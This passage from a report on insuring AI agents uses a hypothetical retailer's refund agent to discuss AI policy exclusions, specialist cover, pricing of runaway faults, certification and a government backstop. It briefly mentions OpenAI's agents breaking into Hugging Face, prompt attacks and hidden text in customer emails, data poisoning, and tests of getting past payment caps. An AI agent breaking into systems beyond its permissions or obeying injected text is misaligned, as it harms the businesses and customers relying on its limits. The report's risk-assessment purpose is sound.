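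A claim could also depend on how the policy defines a "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, the insurer may not have to pay for what an agent does. CSIS reports that, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, security executives were advised to check this definition in their policies.

Liability policies would not necessarily fill the gap. They cover what a company owes to others, so they might pay if customers sued over biased refusals, but not if the retailer had overpaid its customers. The law firm Fenwick warns of "gap risk" because insurers are narrowing their AI cover separately in each type of policy, which may leave some losses that no policy covers.

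Performance cover avoids much of this argument. Berger told Risk & Insurance that Munich Re's product pays when errors exceed the agreed level, whatever the reason. The retailer could ask for similar cover, triggered when the agent pays out money the written refund policy does not allow. The retailer would have to bear a fixed amount of the losses itself, because otherwise the insurer would also pay for the ten ordinary mistakes a day.

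### Exclusions and clearer wordings in late 2026

Many older policies do not mention AI and may therefore cover losses it causes. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, it accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Insurers did not price these policies for those losses, and some are now excluding them.

The most widely available exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, a part of the data company Verisk that writes the standard forms most US general liability insurers build on. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that these optional exclusions have been available since January. One removes coverage for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The refund agent's model fits that definition.

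The retailer would lose less than this suggests, because general liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and harms such as libel, not wrong refunds. But suppose a customer asks whether a kettle with a cracked base is safe, the agent replies that it is, and the kettle starts a fire. The policy might otherwise pay for the damage, but the exclusion could let the insurer refuse. If a clerk had approved the agent's reply, the retailer and the insurer could also argue about whether the fire arose out of AI.

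The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed broader wording that, according to CSIS, excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS is right to call this excessive, since a retailer might lose its cover because a customer wrongly blamed an AI for a clerk's decision.

US state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI losses, CSIS reports, citing The Information. More than 60 insurers have filed such exclusions in 2026. Approval only permits an insurer to use the wording, and AIG, which obtained that permission, said it had no current plans to use it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force in August, which better indicates actual use. That is few in a country with millions of businesses, but customers may not notice the change. *Why your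 clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions are also spreading to professional liability policies, and that most brokers' clients have not checked their cover.

Claims Journal interviewed analysts and eight executives and found that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how existing policy wordings apply to AI rather than adding exclusions. QBE, for example, still covers a conventional cyber incident even if AI caused it. That would help the retailer if an agent let hackers into its network, but not necessarily if the agent only misread the refund policy.

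The position may change again. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions specifically for agentic AI. Executives told Claims Journal that some insurers are discussing exclusions for failures that affect many organisations at once, and for costly decisions by an agent that is working as designed. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging insurance, so they benefit when insurers keep offering it, but Berkley's wording suggests that the warning is sound.

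### Specialist policies

A company whose general policy excludes AI may be able to buy back some of that cover. CSIS describes several specialist products, some of which suit the refund agent better than others.

| Provider | What it covers | Fit with the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Performance below an agreed level | Good for ordinary faults |
| Armilla | Underperformance, made-up or inaccurate output, and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million | Good, if "underperformance" includes wrong payments |
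| AIUC | Failures of AI agents, up to $50 million | Good, if the agent passes AIUC's certification |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Covers customers' claims, but probably not overpayments |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act, as an addition to cyber insurance | Poor: it excludes users of other companies' AI services |

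These descriptions don't determine what a policy would pay. Leung and colleagues say the same of their comparison of 26 insurance products and exclusions, which relies largely on insurers' public statements. The retailer should ask a broker which clause covers each of the eight hazards on its list. Rosanes reports that no "admitted" product replaces the excluded cover for US companies. Admitted insurers are licensed by the state, and a state fund usually pays some of their customers' claims if they fail. Buyers of other policies generally lack that protection.

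### Cover for a runaway weekend

The performance guarantee would be a poor way to insure a runaway fault. At £40 for each wrong case above 2%, it would pay about £107,000 after three days in which the agent got all 3,000 cases wrong. Without the daily cap, the fault would cost £510,000.

The retailer could instead bear the first £60,000, which is what the fault should cost if the cap works, and insure the next £450,000. Suppose the chance of a runaway fault is 2% a year, and the cap fails in one such fault out of ten. The insurer's expected cost is then

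0.02 × 0.1 × £450,000 = £900 a year.

If the retailer had no evidence about the cap, the insurer might assume it would always fail, which would raise the expected cost to £9,000. Spending an afternoon trying to get past the cap could therefore save the retailer far more in premiums than it costs.

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that multiplies expected loss by factors for the system's design, the sector and the risk of correlated losses, then adds a profit margin. The factor for correlated losses could outweigh all the others, because sharing a foundation model made the premium about eight times as high in the earlier example of 1,000 firms. Insurers also have the least evidence about this factor.

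The policy also has to specify how many events a fault counts as. If the 3,000 wrong refunds are one event, the retailer bears £60,000 and the insurer pays £450,000. If each refund is a separate event, each loss is about £170, which is below £60,000, so the insurer pays nothing. Trout and colleagues recall the dispute after the September 11 attacks, when billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. The retailer's policy could treat all wrong payments that result from the same change to the model, instructions or software as a single event.

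### What the model's supplier will pay

OpenAI caps its liability at 12 months' fees, and CSIS reports that other suppliers offer comparable terms. If the retailer pays £3,000 a month for the model, it could recover at most £36,000 of a £510,000 loss, or about 7%, even if it proved that the supplier was at fault.

The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to protect customers against certain claims that AI output infringes someone's rights. This helps a publisher, but none of the refund agent's eight hazards involves such a claim. The retailer could try to negotiate a higher cap, though CSIS notes that even large companies often accept terms from these suppliers that they would refuse from others.

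An insurer may refuse the same part of the risk. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from foundation model failures for now, to avoid correlated losses. This makes sense for the insurer, but it would leave the retailer with almost no protection against the fault it can do least to prevent. Covering these losses up to a low limit would be better for the retailer than excluding them, and the insurer would still know the most it could have to pay.

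The exclusion would also be hard to apply. If the agent refunds the wrong kettle, the model may have invented a fact, or the retailer may have written an ambiguous instruction. Trout and colleagues suggest that investigators could run the same text through the foundation model without the harness and tools, and check the other components separately. But a single repeated run would prove little. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so it has reason to make detailed logs a condition of cover.

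### Certification and independent audit

Proposals for making AI easier to insure address different criteria on Berliner's list. Certification and independent audits are meant to reduce information asymmetry by letting an insurer see how a customer's agent works.

Existing standards differ in how useful they would be to an insurer. Trout and colleagues compare how they treat made-up answers from AI. AIUC-1, a standard from the insurance company AIUC, requires specific safeguards and passing scores in outside tests, which the customer repeats every quarter. NIST's guidance covers the problem and recommends measures, but it is voluntary. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention the problem and leaves organisations to define their own checks. A certificate based on test results is more useful for setting a price, although Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC.

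Even a good certificate can go out of date before the next quarterly test, so the policy should require the retailer to report the changes that trigger a reassessment. AIUC has mixed incentives because it both certifies and insures agents. It loses money if it certifies a bad agent and has to pay claims, but it gains a customer each time an agent passes.

Some US states are considering licensed auditors instead. A Connecticut law signed in June 2026 allows up to five independent verification organisations in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. Courts would give their findings a defined weight as evidence. A bill in Ohio would presume that a company was not liable for harms an auditor had checked for, unless the claimant could prove serious misconduct such as hiding a risk. CSIS supports such schemes in a paper sponsored by Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea. Ohio's approach could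 make liability easier to insure, partly by making it harder for injured people to win compensation. Connecticut's version seems safer because it leaves the decision on liability to the court.

Insurers may not use the information well. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements remained shallow and poorly enforced. Trout and colleagues are more optimistic because the best quarter of cyber insurers consistently pay out a much smaller share of premiums than the market does. But they rank the insurers by that share, so the best quarter would pay out less even if the differences were due to luck. Premium adjustments are a stronger sign that evidence can matter. Cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by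 up to about 40% after engineering inspections.

### Shared incident data

Insurers could better estimate the frequency and average size of losses if they pooled their records. Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of incidents and near misses, and CSIS wants NIST to run an anonymous one. Both are modeled on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which gives pilots who report mistakes some protection from penalties. Both proposals would also make reporting mandatory for severe incidents, because companies have little reason to report those voluntarily.

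The medical precedent is perhaps closer, because it used insurers' own claims. US anaesthetists studied pooled malpractice claims to find safer practices, and Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to reduce deaths and premiums.

For agents, the database would also need to record the model version, the cost of each failure, and the number of runs, which public databases lack. Insurers may not want to share records that give them a competitive advantage, although Trout and colleagues argue that AI changes too quickly for the advantage to last. The database would probably be most useful for common failures such as wrong refunds, which produce enough recent cases to analyse, and least useful for a rare failure of a foundation model.

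### A government backstop

If the maximum loss is larger than insurers can pay, more information will not help. CSIS proposes preparing a scheme based on the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents in three layers. As Trout and colleagues describe it, ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility for the rest. Both groups prefer this to the US terrorism insurance scheme, which Trout and colleagues call a straight subsidy and which may have made companies less careful.

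Nuclear plants are easier to cover in this way than AI. The US has only about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, while companies have built foundation models into many business processes. The law would have to define in advance which AI failures qualify. The drug company Merck spent years in a dispute worth about $1.4 billion over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. A vague definition of an AI catastrophe could cause similar delays when companies most needed the money.

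The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think worries about insuring AI are exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will develop. CSIS replies that if they are right, a government backstop would cost nothing, since it would never pay. But a backstop can encourage companies to take risks even before it pays anything. It is more sensible to design the backstop now and promise money only once there is better loss data, which is close to what CSIS recommends. Certification and shared data are worth pursuing sooner, because they would also help with everyday failures.

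### What to show an underwriter

An underwriter will probably start with the agent's design. Trout and colleagues suggest asking about the "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted text, access private data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The refund agent does all three. Fixed replies reduce what it can leak, but it still pays money in response to messages from strangers. The retailer should admit this and show what limits the damage.

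The file for the underwriter should contain:

- **Scope:** the agent's task, tools and permissions, the most it can pay, and the manager responsible for it.
- **Versions:** the exact model, instructions, software and refund policy that the retailer tested.
- **Ordinary faults:** the number of cases checked, the faults found by type, and the results for customers who write in imperfect English.
- **Attacks:** the number of attempts on this agent, how many succeeded, and how much hidden text arrives in real emails.
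- **Limits:** every attempt to get past the £200 limit and the £50,000 daily cap, including any that worked before the retailer fixed them.
- **Stopping time:** the results of unannounced drills, including one at 3 am on a Sunday.
- **Human review:** the 35 of 50 planted errors that clerks caught, with their workload at the time.
- **Monitoring:** how many cases staff audit each day, and how long a doubled fault rate could go unnoticed.
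- **Logs:** one complete case that an outsider can reconstruct without the retailer's help.
- **History:** past incidents and near misses, what they cost, and what the retailer changed afterwards.
- **Supplier:** the notice it gives before changing or withdrawing a model, its liability cap, and the retailer's tested fallback.
- **Worst case:** the loss from a runaway weekend with and without the cap, and the assumptions behind both figures.
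- **Existing insurance:** the full wording of current policies, including any AI exclusions and the definitions of "user" and "unauthorised access".
- **Changes:** which changes the retailer will report during the policy, and how soon.
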